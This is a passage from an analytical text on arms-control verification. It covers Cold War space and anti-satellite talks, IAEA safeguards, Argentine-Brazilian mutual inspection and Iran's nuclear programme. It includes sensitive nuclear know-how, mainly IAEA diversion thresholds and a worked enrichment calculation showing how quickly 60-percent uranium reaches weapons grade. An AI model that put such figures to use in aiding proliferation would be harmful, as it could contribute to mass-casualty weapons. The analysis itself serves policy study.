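What a state can prove about a technology may change as the technology develops. In Vaynman and Volpe's data set, long-range rockets and spacecraft moved in opposite directions around 1970. Rockets entered the permissive zone, where technology puts few obstacles in the way of an agreement, while spacecraft moved from that zone into the dead zone. The comparison is unusually useful because the same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, were negotiating over both.

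### Missiles and space launchers

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and in the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets for both. American reconnaissance satellites had recently begun to photograph Soviet territory. In December 1962, a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, reported that the agencies had identified the main Soviet space facilities and that the space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. Because of this overlap, analysts could not be sure what the launch pads they had located were for.

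In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The United States wanted extensive inspections of space launch sites as well as missile bases, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe blame the difficulty of telling space rockets from missiles. That was a real obstacle, but the Soviet Union had a reason to refuse a freeze even if it had been willing to admit inspectors, because the United States had far more long-range missiles at the time and a freeze would have preserved its lead.

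By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles looked different. Launchers had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, and they still flew from well-known sites with open pads and extensive support equipment. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun to put its missiles in hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, intelligence analysts had little trouble telling the two apart. They wrote that more complicated space missions had required the Soviet Union to develop boosters and launch facilities distinct from those of the missile force.

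The United States then stopped demanding inspections in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced agreements on long-range missiles in 1972 and 1979. Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other's activities. Both also promised not to interfere with these means of verification, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, a history that the US Office of Technology Assessment (1985) wrote for Congress.

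The Soviet Union built silos to protect its missiles from attack, not to reassure its rivals. A government that wanted to pass off its missiles as space launchers would have had to leave them on open pads that its rival had already located, where they would have lost much of their military value. This is probably why the difference was so convincing. As with a good costly signal, a cheat would have had to give up a lot to imitate it. The difference also eased the worry about later conversion, since a few exposed launch pads were a poor substitute for a large force in silos.

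The main rival explanation is that reconnaissance improved. The two estimates count against the simplest version of this, because American satellites could already find the launch sites in 1962, eight years before the date Vaynman and Volpe give for the change. The 1971 estimate also discusses changes in the rockets, not in the cameras. But an intelligence report on Soviet rockets would naturally focus on the rockets, and sharper or more frequent photographs must have made the differences easier to confirm. The estimates are therefore good evidence that the physical changes mattered, but weaker evidence that better satellites did not. Politics also helped, because the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet Union's rise to rough parity had made both governments more interested in limits, as Vaynman and Volpe accept.

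### Satellites and the Space Shuttle

Early spacecraft could do so little that their purposes were fairly easy to identify. A 1966 American report concluded that concealing a programme to put bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult". The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but provided for no inspections, and American officials were content to rely on their own intelligence.

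The treaty did not ban anti-satellite weapons that used conventional explosives or were based on the ground. The United States tested a weapon against a satellite in 1959 and operated nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands in the 1960s. The Soviet Union tested its own system between 1968 and 1971 and again from 1976 to 1978. By then these weapons threatened the satellites that had made inspectors unnecessary under SALT. The *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, written around March 1979, gave the safety of those satellites as a reason to seek an agreement.

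Spacecraft were also becoming able to manoeuvre close to one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the approach would look much the same from the ground. The most prominent new craft was the American Space Shuttle, a reusable crewed vehicle that could release satellites into orbit and bring them back. It first flew in 1981, but the Soviet Union was already worried about it when talks on anti-satellite weapons opened in Helsinki in June 1978. Soviet officials feared that it could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

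During the talks, Soviet negotiators often asked to count the Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans regarded it as civilian and replied that they would not use it against satellites "in any respect". They could have said this whatever they intended, and they struggled to devise a provision that would let the Soviet Union verify it.

The Shuttle was also not strictly civilian. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that it was the launch vehicle for American government payloads, including the satellites that monitored Soviet compliance with arms agreements. An inspector checking the cargo bay for weapons before launch might have found none but learned a good deal about an American spy satellite.

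Soviet concern about the Shuttle outlasted the talks. In August 1981, four months after the first flight, Moscow proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit that expressly covered "piloted space vessels of multiple use". In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memo for the White House's national security adviser, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance might have prompted the proposal. A second Soviet draft, in 1983, would have banned any military use of crewed spacecraft. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the United States was unlikely to accept this because it would restrict the Shuttle.

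The United States had similar suspicions about Soviet spacecraft. In 1982 the CIA concluded that the space station Mir, which the Soviet Union had yet to launch, would provide cover for military research, including work on anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration worried that a Soviet craft could destroy an American one while appearing to attempt an ordinary docking.

### Why inspection was both necessary and unacceptable

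In March 1984, President Reagan sent Congress a report on arms control in space, which Congress had required before releasing some of the money for an American anti-satellite weapon. The report argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Watching from a distance would not reveal whether a spacecraft was hiding this ability, though inspections might, in principle.

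An early Soviet bomb in orbit would have been a separate and conspicuous project. By the 1980s, though, inspectors would have learned much more than whether a weapon was present. American forces used satellites for surveillance and precision strikes, and commercial satellites served businesses such as shipping. The report warned that the information that inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk" to military and civilian uses of space.

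The United States could also tolerate little cheating. In a comment on two congressional resolutions, now in the CIA's public archive, the US government noted that American and allied security depended on a small number of satellites, so even small-scale cheating could do disproportionate harm. Inspectors would have had to catch nearly every hidden weapon, which would have required more access to the systems Washington most wanted to protect.

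### What stopped the talks

Vaynman and Volpe count the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons as strong support for their theory. The State Department's *Preface* to its published records partly supports their view, naming technical definitions and the Soviet position on the Shuttle as obstacles. But messages from the final months of the talks emphasise a different dispute.

By spring 1979 the delegations were discussing a promise not to damage, destroy or change the course of each other's spacecraft. The Soviet side wanted an exception for spacecraft that committed "hostile acts". In May, the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow reported progress on a joint text without mentioning the Shuttle, and said that this exception might be the hardest issue left.

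*Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* (Buchheim, 1979) records the Soviet negotiator, Khlestov, arguing that a country might have only minutes or hours to respond to a hostile spacecraft, while withdrawing from a treaty would take weeks or months. Buchheim, who led the American delegation, could not take seriously the idea of a spacecraft that might suddenly destroy Cleveland. He said the United States would know beforehand if the Soviet Union built one. A ban on attacks does not require anyone to tell civilian spacecraft from weapons, but Khlestov's exception for hostile spacecraft brought back into the treaty the fear that one could quickly be converted into the other.

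The end of détente, the period of calmer relations in the 1970s, explains part of the failure. *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons* (Yungblud and Zboyev 2019) finds that the talks paused while the governments waited for the second SALT agreement to be ratified, then lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the disagreements predated the invasion, and that talks failed again in the late 1980s, when the superpowers were agreeing to elaborate inspections of missiles.

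Lack of interest in a ban is harder to dismiss. The Soviet Union had a working interceptor and the United States had yet to test its newer one, so a permanent test ban could have left the Americans behind. In *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program*, Reagan (1987) restated a 1982 policy that made deploying an American weapon a goal. In his letter accompanying the 1984 report (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan listed the threat from Soviet targeting and reconnaissance satellites as a separate obstacle to a ban, and perfect inspections would not have removed that threat.

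Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko called the American objection about verification a pretext, according to The Press' *U.S. cool on move to ban space weapons* (1984). The White House accused Moscow of wanting a monopoly. By 1984 the United States would probably have rejected even a ban it could verify. The Carter administration is better evidence for the theory, because it wanted an agreement but had no good way to prove the Shuttle was harmless.

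### Servicing craft and debris removal

The same problem now affects spacecraft that refuel satellites or clear debris. Vaynman and Volpe observe that a net for catching debris closely resembles a weapon for capturing satellites.

Operators differ in how much they disclose. The Japanese company Astroscale launched an inspection craft, ADRAS-J, in 2024. It named the target in advance and published photographs as the craft approached. The target was a discarded Japanese rocket stage, so no other country had reason to fear for its property. China launched Shijian-25 in January 2025 and said the satellite would test refuelling and ways to extend satellites' lives. That summer Shijian-25 met Shijian-21, which had towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of its orbit in 2022. China published little about the meeting at the time, and American surveillance satellites moved close enough to watch.

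Photographs and advance notice help show what a craft is doing on a particular mission. If most operators give notice, unannounced approaches are also easier to recognise as unusual. But a craft that can safely grasp its owner's dead satellite may also be able to grasp a rival's working one, and the rival can learn this from the same photographs.

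## Nuclear inspections that reassured: West Germany, Argentina and Brazil

Foreign inspectors have routinely visited nuclear plants for half a century. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, nuclear technology is far less integrated than space technology, where inspectors aboard a spacecraft would have seen too much. The IAEA conducts most nuclear inspections, and its method is closer to auditing than to spying.

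### Counting uranium and plutonium

When a state without nuclear weapons joins the NPT, it concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material, gives the agency the design of every plant that will handle any, and keeps accounts of what enters, leaves and stays. About once a year, the operator of a plant measures its whole stock, and the inspectors check the result:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

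The difference between the nuclear material in a facility's records and the amount inspectors find should be zero at a power reactor, where fuel comes in large assemblies that they can count. It is seldom zero at a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error.

Inspectors audit the records, count and weigh containers, and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks these measures have to defeat, such as false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection.

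The agency also needs to know how much missing material matters and how soon it must detect the loss. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its estimates of conversion time assume that the state has already built and tested everything else the weapon needs. The last column gives the detection times that the IAEA has traditionally aimed for.

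| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

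The annual balance is meant to catch a state that removes a significant quantity a little at a time, and the more frequent checks are meant to catch one that removes it all at once. The top row shows a weakness, because a state with a stock of plutonium metal could make its bomb parts in ten days and still be weeks away from the next inspection.

Measurement error can hide missing material at large plants. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 percent, or 8 kg. If inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they will raise an alarm only when at least about 13 kg appears to be missing. They would then detect the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium) about 26 percent of the time. To detect it 95 percent of the time, they would have to cut the error to about 0.3 percent. Inspectors therefore also have to rely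 on seals, cameras and surprise visits.

### West Germany in 1967

West Germany was an early test of whether a state would accept such inspections to satisfy a rival. The National Security Archive highlights a declassified American intelligence estimate from 1966 that the country could produce enough material for a nuclear weapon within two years. In 1954 Bonn had promised its Western allies not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. That promise did not rule out making them abroad with partners, and the Soviet Union wanted a firmer guarantee.

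Under the draft NPT, IAEA inspectors would enter West German plants, and some of them might come from communist countries. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a State Department intelligence memo, reports that several members of parliament and scientists expected these inspectors to steal industrial secrets. Werner Marx, a defence expert in the governing Christian Democratic party, feared that Moscow would hamper German research by alleging that civilian projects were secretly meant for weapons. Western officials replied that a country could veto any individual inspector. The United States also suggested that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, could carry out the inspections for a transitional period.

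According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials also saw a benefit in inspections, which would let Moscow check that Bonn was not secretly building a bomb and so give Moscow less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe add that Bonn mentioned no risk to secrets outside its nuclear industry, as their theory would predict.

The memo supports the theory less than this suggests, because Hughes thought the main objections were political rather than about espionage. Critics expected the treaty to rank West Germany permanently below Britain and France and to rule out a future European nuclear force. The US embassy suspected that some of them simply wanted to keep the option of a West German bomb. If critics complained about espionage partly as a respectable way to voice these objections, the narrow scope of their complaints is poor evidence of how much the inspectors could have learned.

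Some critics objected to reassuring Moscow at all, arguing that accepting limits from a traditional enemy was very different from accepting them from allies. Another declassified paper in the National Security Archive records the complaint that the treaty would give the Soviet Union the assurance it had long wanted without its giving anything in return. Some West German politicians had hoped to use Soviet anxiety to gain concessions in talks on reunification, and in their view inspections that eased that anxiety weakened West Germany's bargaining position.

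Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger never approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). West Germany signed it on 28 November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt replaced him, and ratified it in 1975. The change of government explains the timing of the signature better than any feature of reactors does. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes the signature as a first step in Brandt's new policy towards the East, which led to a treaty with Moscow in 1970. Inspections let Brandt offer Moscow more than a promise, but it is hard to separate their effect on Soviet fears from the effect of his wider policy.

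West Germany also helped to shape the inspection rules, which reflected its worries. In routine inspections, the IAEA would follow the flow of material at agreed "strategic points" in declared plants, and its inspectors would have no general right to roam. This protected industrial secrets, but it also meant that a government could hide forbidden work by doing it somewhere else.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

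Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme while it belonged to the NPT. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. They discovered the secret programme after the Gulf War of 1991, when they had much wider powers. Iraqi scientists had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the IAEA had no routine reason to enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel, but the war cut this effort short.

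The accounts had been correct but incomplete. Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not, but the IAEA had few ways to find material that a government left out.

In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States can choose to add this protocol to their basic safeguards agreement. Those that do must report on their uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can request access to many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The disclosure problem shaped these rules too, so a host may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets.

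The IAEA normally concludes only that a state's declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. If the state has a Protocol, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country has done so. To do this, it must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or hidden anything elsewhere. As of 2026 the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union (2026). A pending evaluation does not imply wrongdoing, since inspectors need years to become familiar with a large nuclear industry.

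The two verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence. Inspectors can weigh a declared stock of plutonium, but they can only infer that there is no secret plant from finding no traces in the places where one would leave them. Neither verdict covers the future. When the IAEA analyses how a state could obtain material for a bomb, it considers only what is technically possible and does not judge whether the state intends to try.

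### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil reassured each other before either had joined the NPT. Both had enrichment programmes outside international inspection. In November 1983 Argentina announced, after first telling Brazil, that it had enriched uranium at a secret plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil's navy was developing centrifuges in a programme that ran parallel to the country's official, inspected one. Brazil likewise told Argentina before President José Sarney announced the navy programme's success in 1987.

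Argentina and Brazil also claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, supposedly for projects such as digging canals. Any nuclear device that could dig a canal would work as a bomb, and India had called its 1974 test "peaceful" as well.

In July 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, took Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu. The following April, Sarney received Alfonsín at the navy's enrichment centre in Iperó, in the state of São Paulo. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, closed a deep shaft that the military had dug at Cachimbo, an air force site in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. Later that year, Collor and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, renounced all nuclear explosions.

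In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement that limited them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. The Quadripartite Agreement, signed that December, added the IAEA to this system. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

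These acts differed in what they would have cost a government that still wanted a bomb, and in what the neighbour could verify:

| Act | Cost to a government that wanted a bomb | What the neighbour could check |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of an announcement | Very little | That a programme existed |
| A presidential visit | The secrecy of the site | Almost nothing about enrichment levels |
| Closing the test shaft | The time and money to dig another | The state of that shaft |
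| Renouncing "peaceful" explosions | Its best excuse for a test | Whether a test took place |
| Joint inspections | The use of declared plants for weapons | The material at those plants |

Renouncing peaceful explosions comes closest to a costly signal in the strict sense, because only a country that wanted more than electricity would lose much by it. The visits verified little, since a president on a guided tour cannot measure enrichment. But they reduced the fear of hidden activity, because each host showed its rival where to look and, in a conflict, where to strike.

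ABACC mainly provides verification, but it also ties each government's hands, because expelling the neighbour's inspectors would clearly break the agreement. Mutual inspection eases the disclosure problem too. An Argentine inspector may learn something useful at a Brazilian plant, but Brazilian inspectors can do the same in Argentina, so neither side gains a lasting advantage.

Democracy explains only part of this change, because relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve under military rule. In 1979 the two countries and Paraguay settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 the two military governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Brazil then gave Argentina diplomatic help during the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents had their own reason to open the plants, since a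 foreign inspector could help them watch their armed forces.

By the time ABACC began work, neither Argentina nor Brazil seriously expected to fight the other. Their fading rivalry was probably the main reason they accepted inspections, while civilian rule helped turn better relations into binding institutions. ABACC is therefore better evidence that inspectors can preserve trust than that they can create it between enemies. It has still been useful, because each country can use it to check on the other whenever a new government or project raises doubts.

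### Brazil's screens and its submarine

Brazil has continued to limit what inspectors may see. In 2004, when it was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, it put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let the IAEA look behind them. Brazil said it was protecting its own technology. Some outside experts suspected that it was hiding a design copied from abroad. Later that year, Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise that let inspectors see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges and check the uranium going in and out, while the centrifuges stayed covered.

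These measures can show whether the plant is making reactor fuel. They show less about how quickly it could make material for a weapon, because the screens hide the size of the centrifuges, which is a clue to how much they can enrich. Brazil has also declined to sign an Additional Protocol. In a statement to the 2015 NPT review conference, published by the United Nations, it described its nuclear material as "doubly verified", by ABACC and the IAEA, but the two inspectorates check the same declared material, which does not amount to a search for undeclared material.

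A nuclear-powered submarine now poses a harder problem. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear material, including propulsion. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state that has made an arrangement with the IAEA may withdraw material from normal inspection while the material is in such use. In the critique *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official, traces this clause largely to West Germany and Italy and argues that it could let a state divert fuel and the agency lose track of it. The Quadripartite Agreement has its own version, which calls for "special procedures", and the IAEA (2024) reports that Brazil asked in December 2021 to begin talks on them.

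Brazil's problem is that data about the reactor may also reveal what the submarine can do. In Estadão's *Brasil não abre mão de sigilo de reator de submarino*, the admiral then running the programme said Brazil accepted inspections but wanted to keep the vessel's operational capabilities secret. In Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who has run the programme since 2024, likewise says Brazil cannot agree to anything that compromises its defence, and he opposes an Additional Protocol. The talks have no deadline, and the navy doesn't expect to launch the submarine before 2037.

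In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the submarine makes one part of nuclear technology more integrated, since the same inspection now involves both fuel and naval tactics. It also narrows what Brazil has to prove. Brazil claims that the uranium at Resende is for civilian use, but the submarine is openly military, so Brazil has to show only that none of its fuel has gone into a bomb. Inspectors might be able to check this with seals and with measurements before the fuel enters the reactor and after it comes out. While the submarine is on patrol, a rival would have to rely on the seals until the fuel can be measured again.

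Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* says that no country has yet concluded such an arrangement. Australia and South Korea are also negotiating. South Korea plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, which it would have to enrich much further for a weapon, and the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for it every year since 2007. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China nevertheless objected. Its ambassador told the agency's board in November 2026 that all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel, instead of leaving it to technical talks between the IAEA and Seoul. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate. China may simply want to obstruct an American ally's submarines, but an arrangement it regards as illegitimate will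 do little to reassure it, however sound the seals are.

### States that profit from doubt

Some West Germans did not necessarily want a bomb, but wanted Moscow to keep worrying about one until it offered something in return for their restraint. They differed from the honest states discussed so far, which want their rivals to believe them.

Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, examines how weaker states have used the possibility of building a bomb to win concessions from superpowers. Such a state must convince the superpower both that it might go further and that it will stop once it has received the concessions. A state with little nuclear technology cannot make the threat believable, while a state very close to a bomb can do so easily but struggles to convince anyone that it will stop. Volpe concludes from four comparative case studies that a state needs just enough capacity to make the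 threat, but not so much that its assurances fail.

Suppose a superpower will offer concessions to prevent a bomb only if a state could otherwise build one within five years, and will trust the state's promise of restraint only if breaking it would take at least a year. A state ten years from a bomb gets nothing, because the threat is too distant to worry the superpower. A state two weeks away also gets nothing, unless it first dismantles enough equipment to put itself at least a year away. States one to five years away can bargain. Inspectors can lower the one-year minimum, because a superpower that would learn of a breach at once can accept a shorter time between the breach and a bomb.

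This makes a civilian programme harder to interpret. When a rival sees an oversized enrichment plant and a government reluctant to accept inspections, that government may be pursuing a bomb, developing a peaceful industry out of national pride, or waiting for an offer. Observers have interpreted Iran's programme in all three ways. A government waiting for an offer will withhold good evidence of peaceful intent until it gets something in return, so the lack of such evidence does not prove that it wants a weapon.

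Doubt about the purpose of a nuclear programme can also make it easier for a state to back down. The political scientist Reid Pauly argued in 2022 that a government caught working towards a bomb is more likely to comply with demands to stop if it can deny having broken the rules. A confession could reduce its support at home and damage its standing abroad. Because nuclear technology has civilian uses, the government can instead describe the work as peaceful research that it has decided to end, and its opponents can choose not to challenge that account.

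A government that denies having had a weapons programme cannot easily hand over its files, which leaves a gap in the record. To establish that nothing remains hidden, inspectors need to know what the state built, how much material it made and who worked on it.

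## Iran: why inspections and limits did not settle the question of intent

Iran has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful, and few countries have had more inspectors in their plants. The United States and Israel nevertheless bombed those plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. As of December 2026 the IAEA cannot say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is.

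### A peaceful claim with a hidden past

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, where it also planned a reactor well suited to making plutonium. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because the plant held no nuclear material. But it soon admitted that it had failed to report uranium bought from China in 1991 and had used some of it in secret experiments. In 2009 Western leaders exposed another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

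The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar’s take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), Reid Pauly says that Iran then turned to hedging, developing its know-how and keeping the option of a bomb open. Nothing public suggests that the weapons programme restarted. The IAEA's 2015 assessment found a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some scattered work until 2009, none of which went beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills.

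Iran has never admitted to past work on nuclear weapons. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, on Iran's dilemma. If Iran confessed to even minor military work, its accusers would take this as proof that it could not be trusted, but if it stayed silent, it prolonged the original concealment. The IAEA closed its inquiry in 2015 without a confession. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of weapons files from a Tehran warehouse, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites.

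Iran's enrichment also went far beyond any evident civilian need. Its only power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 percent, as JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) notes. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching to 60 percent. It said the material was for medical isotopes, but these could account for only a small part of the hundreds of kilograms it later made.

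### Why 60 percent is close to 90

Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes almost all the enrichment work needed for a bomb, even though the percentage suggests two-thirds. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment it has 26. At 60 percent it has only two for every three atoms of uranium-235, so a plant has already removed nearly all the atoms it needs to remove.

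Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, in which uranium-235 makes up the shares *f*, *p* and *w*, the work is

*P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The table applies this formula to one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 90 percent. It assumes that the waste from each step has the enrichment level of the row above, or 0.3 percent for natural uranium. The last column is based on a hypothetical small plant with 170 modern centrifuges that each do 5 units of work a year.

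| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Time in the small plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 percent) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 6.3 years |
| 3.67 percent | 840 kg | 1,460 units | 1.7 years |
| 20 percent | 147 kg | 290 units | 4 months |
| 60 percent | 49 kg | 62 units | 27 days |

At 60 percent enrichment, only about 1 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade remains, which agrees with the figure arms control analysts usually give. A state with such a stock needs only a small plant to finish enriching it, and a small plant is easier to hide. The state would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon.

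### The 2015 deal as a set of signals

In July 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits and close monitoring in return for the lifting of nuclear-related sanctions. As signals, the limits differed in how long they lasted and how easily Iran could undo them:

| Limit | Duration | What it would take to undo |
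|---|---|---|
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years | Days or weeks |
| A stock of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, about 200 kg of uranium | 15 years | Months of enrichment |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | Months, since the others went into storage inside Iran |
| A new design for the Arak reactor, and no other heavy-water reactors | 15 years for the ban on others | Years, since Iran filled the old core with concrete |
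| Continuous monitoring of centrifuge production and of uranium mills | 20 and 25 years | A government order |

Negotiators judged the package by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials put this at two or three months before the deal and at least a year under it. The arithmetic above gives similar results. Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 old centrifuges, each doing roughly 0.9 units a year. Because it already had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, only 1,460 units of work remained, which would have taken about two months. Under the deal, 5,060 centrifuges starting with 200 kg of low-enriched uranium would have had to do about 4,400 units, which would have taken almost exactly a year.

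Pauly calls the choice of one year somewhat arbitrary, but a year was long enough to detect a secret weapons effort and destroy it by force. The deal was therefore designed to give warning if Iran's intentions changed, without anyone having to know what they were.

If Iran wanted a bomb, shipping out nearly all its enriched uranium and disabling the Arak reactor core were the steps that would have set it back most, because it would have had to repeat years of work. But disabling the core was a weaker signal than it looked. In 2019 Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran had quietly bought spare tubes for the core.

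Opponents of the deal objected most to the expiry dates. A government that wanted a bomb in 2035 could comply until the limits lapsed and then legally build a large enrichment industry. Defenders replied that Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no expiry date, that some of the monitoring would outlast the limits, and that ten or fifteen years of warning time was better than none. Both sides had a point, because the deal gave good evidence about Iran's present use of the technology and some about hidden activity, but could only postpone the question of what Iran would want later.

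### Pauly's assurance dilemma

A state also has to decide whether its rival will reward restraint. Pauly studies coercion, in which one government threatens another to change its behaviour. American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how scholars count. The usual explanation is that the target thinks the threat is a bluff or can bear the punishment. Pauly adds that the target may fully believe the threat and still refuse, because it expects to be punished whatever it does.

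A government that makes a threat therefore also has to assure its target that compliance will bring relief. Pauly describes an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a government's threats more believable tend to make its assurances less believable. For example, involving more allies and legislators makes sanctions harsher, but more people then have to agree to lift them.

The same logic applies to openness. In the earlier worked example, an honest state gained 5 from being believed and lost 1 by admitting inspectors. If it expects the reward to arrive only with probability *q*, it should admit them only when 5*q* is greater than 1, or *q* is above 20 percent. If inspections might also help an enemy bomb the state, raising the loss to 4, *q* has to be above 80 percent. An honest state that distrusts its rival enough will therefore refuse inspections, as a cheat would.

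Pauly finds three reasons why Iran doubted American assurances, and a remedy that Washington tried for each:

- Iran feared that the United States would relabel nuclear sanctions as sanctions over missiles or terrorism. The Obama administration kept the talks to the nuclear issue and tied particular sanctions to it.
- Congress and Israel were not party to the talks and could wreck a deal. The administration tried to show that it could restrain them.
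- Iran feared that concessions would reveal guilty secrets and invite new demands. The United States let it see how much it already knew.

The history of the talks fits this account reasonably well. From 2003 to 2005 Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, but the United States stayed out and insisted that Iran enrich no uranium, so Iran had little reason to think that a deal would bind Washington. The United States joined the offer in 2006, but its secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said that year that security assurances were "not on the table". President Obama tried friendliness without much pressure in 2009, and that also failed. The breakthrough came after sanctions halved Iran's crude oil exports between 2011 and 2013 and the American and Iranian governments opened a secret channel in Oman.

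It is harder to show that assurance made the difference. By 2013 the sanctions were much more painful, Iran had elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on relief from them, and the United States had offered to accept limited enrichment. On the last point, Pauly notes that the outline of a deal with some enrichment was clear to everyone by 2006. The other two changes coincided with the assurances, and a single case cannot show which mattered. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was still unconvinced in April 2015, when he warned his officials that the Americans "will laugh at you" once they had got what they wanted.

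### Withdrawal and expansion

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. His administration argued that pressure would produce a better agreement. Obama had managed the opponents who tried to derail the deal in 2015, but he could not bind his successor. Applying James Fearon's work on bargaining, Manara Magazine (2026) argues that once a state reverses its commitments, the value of any later assurance collapses.

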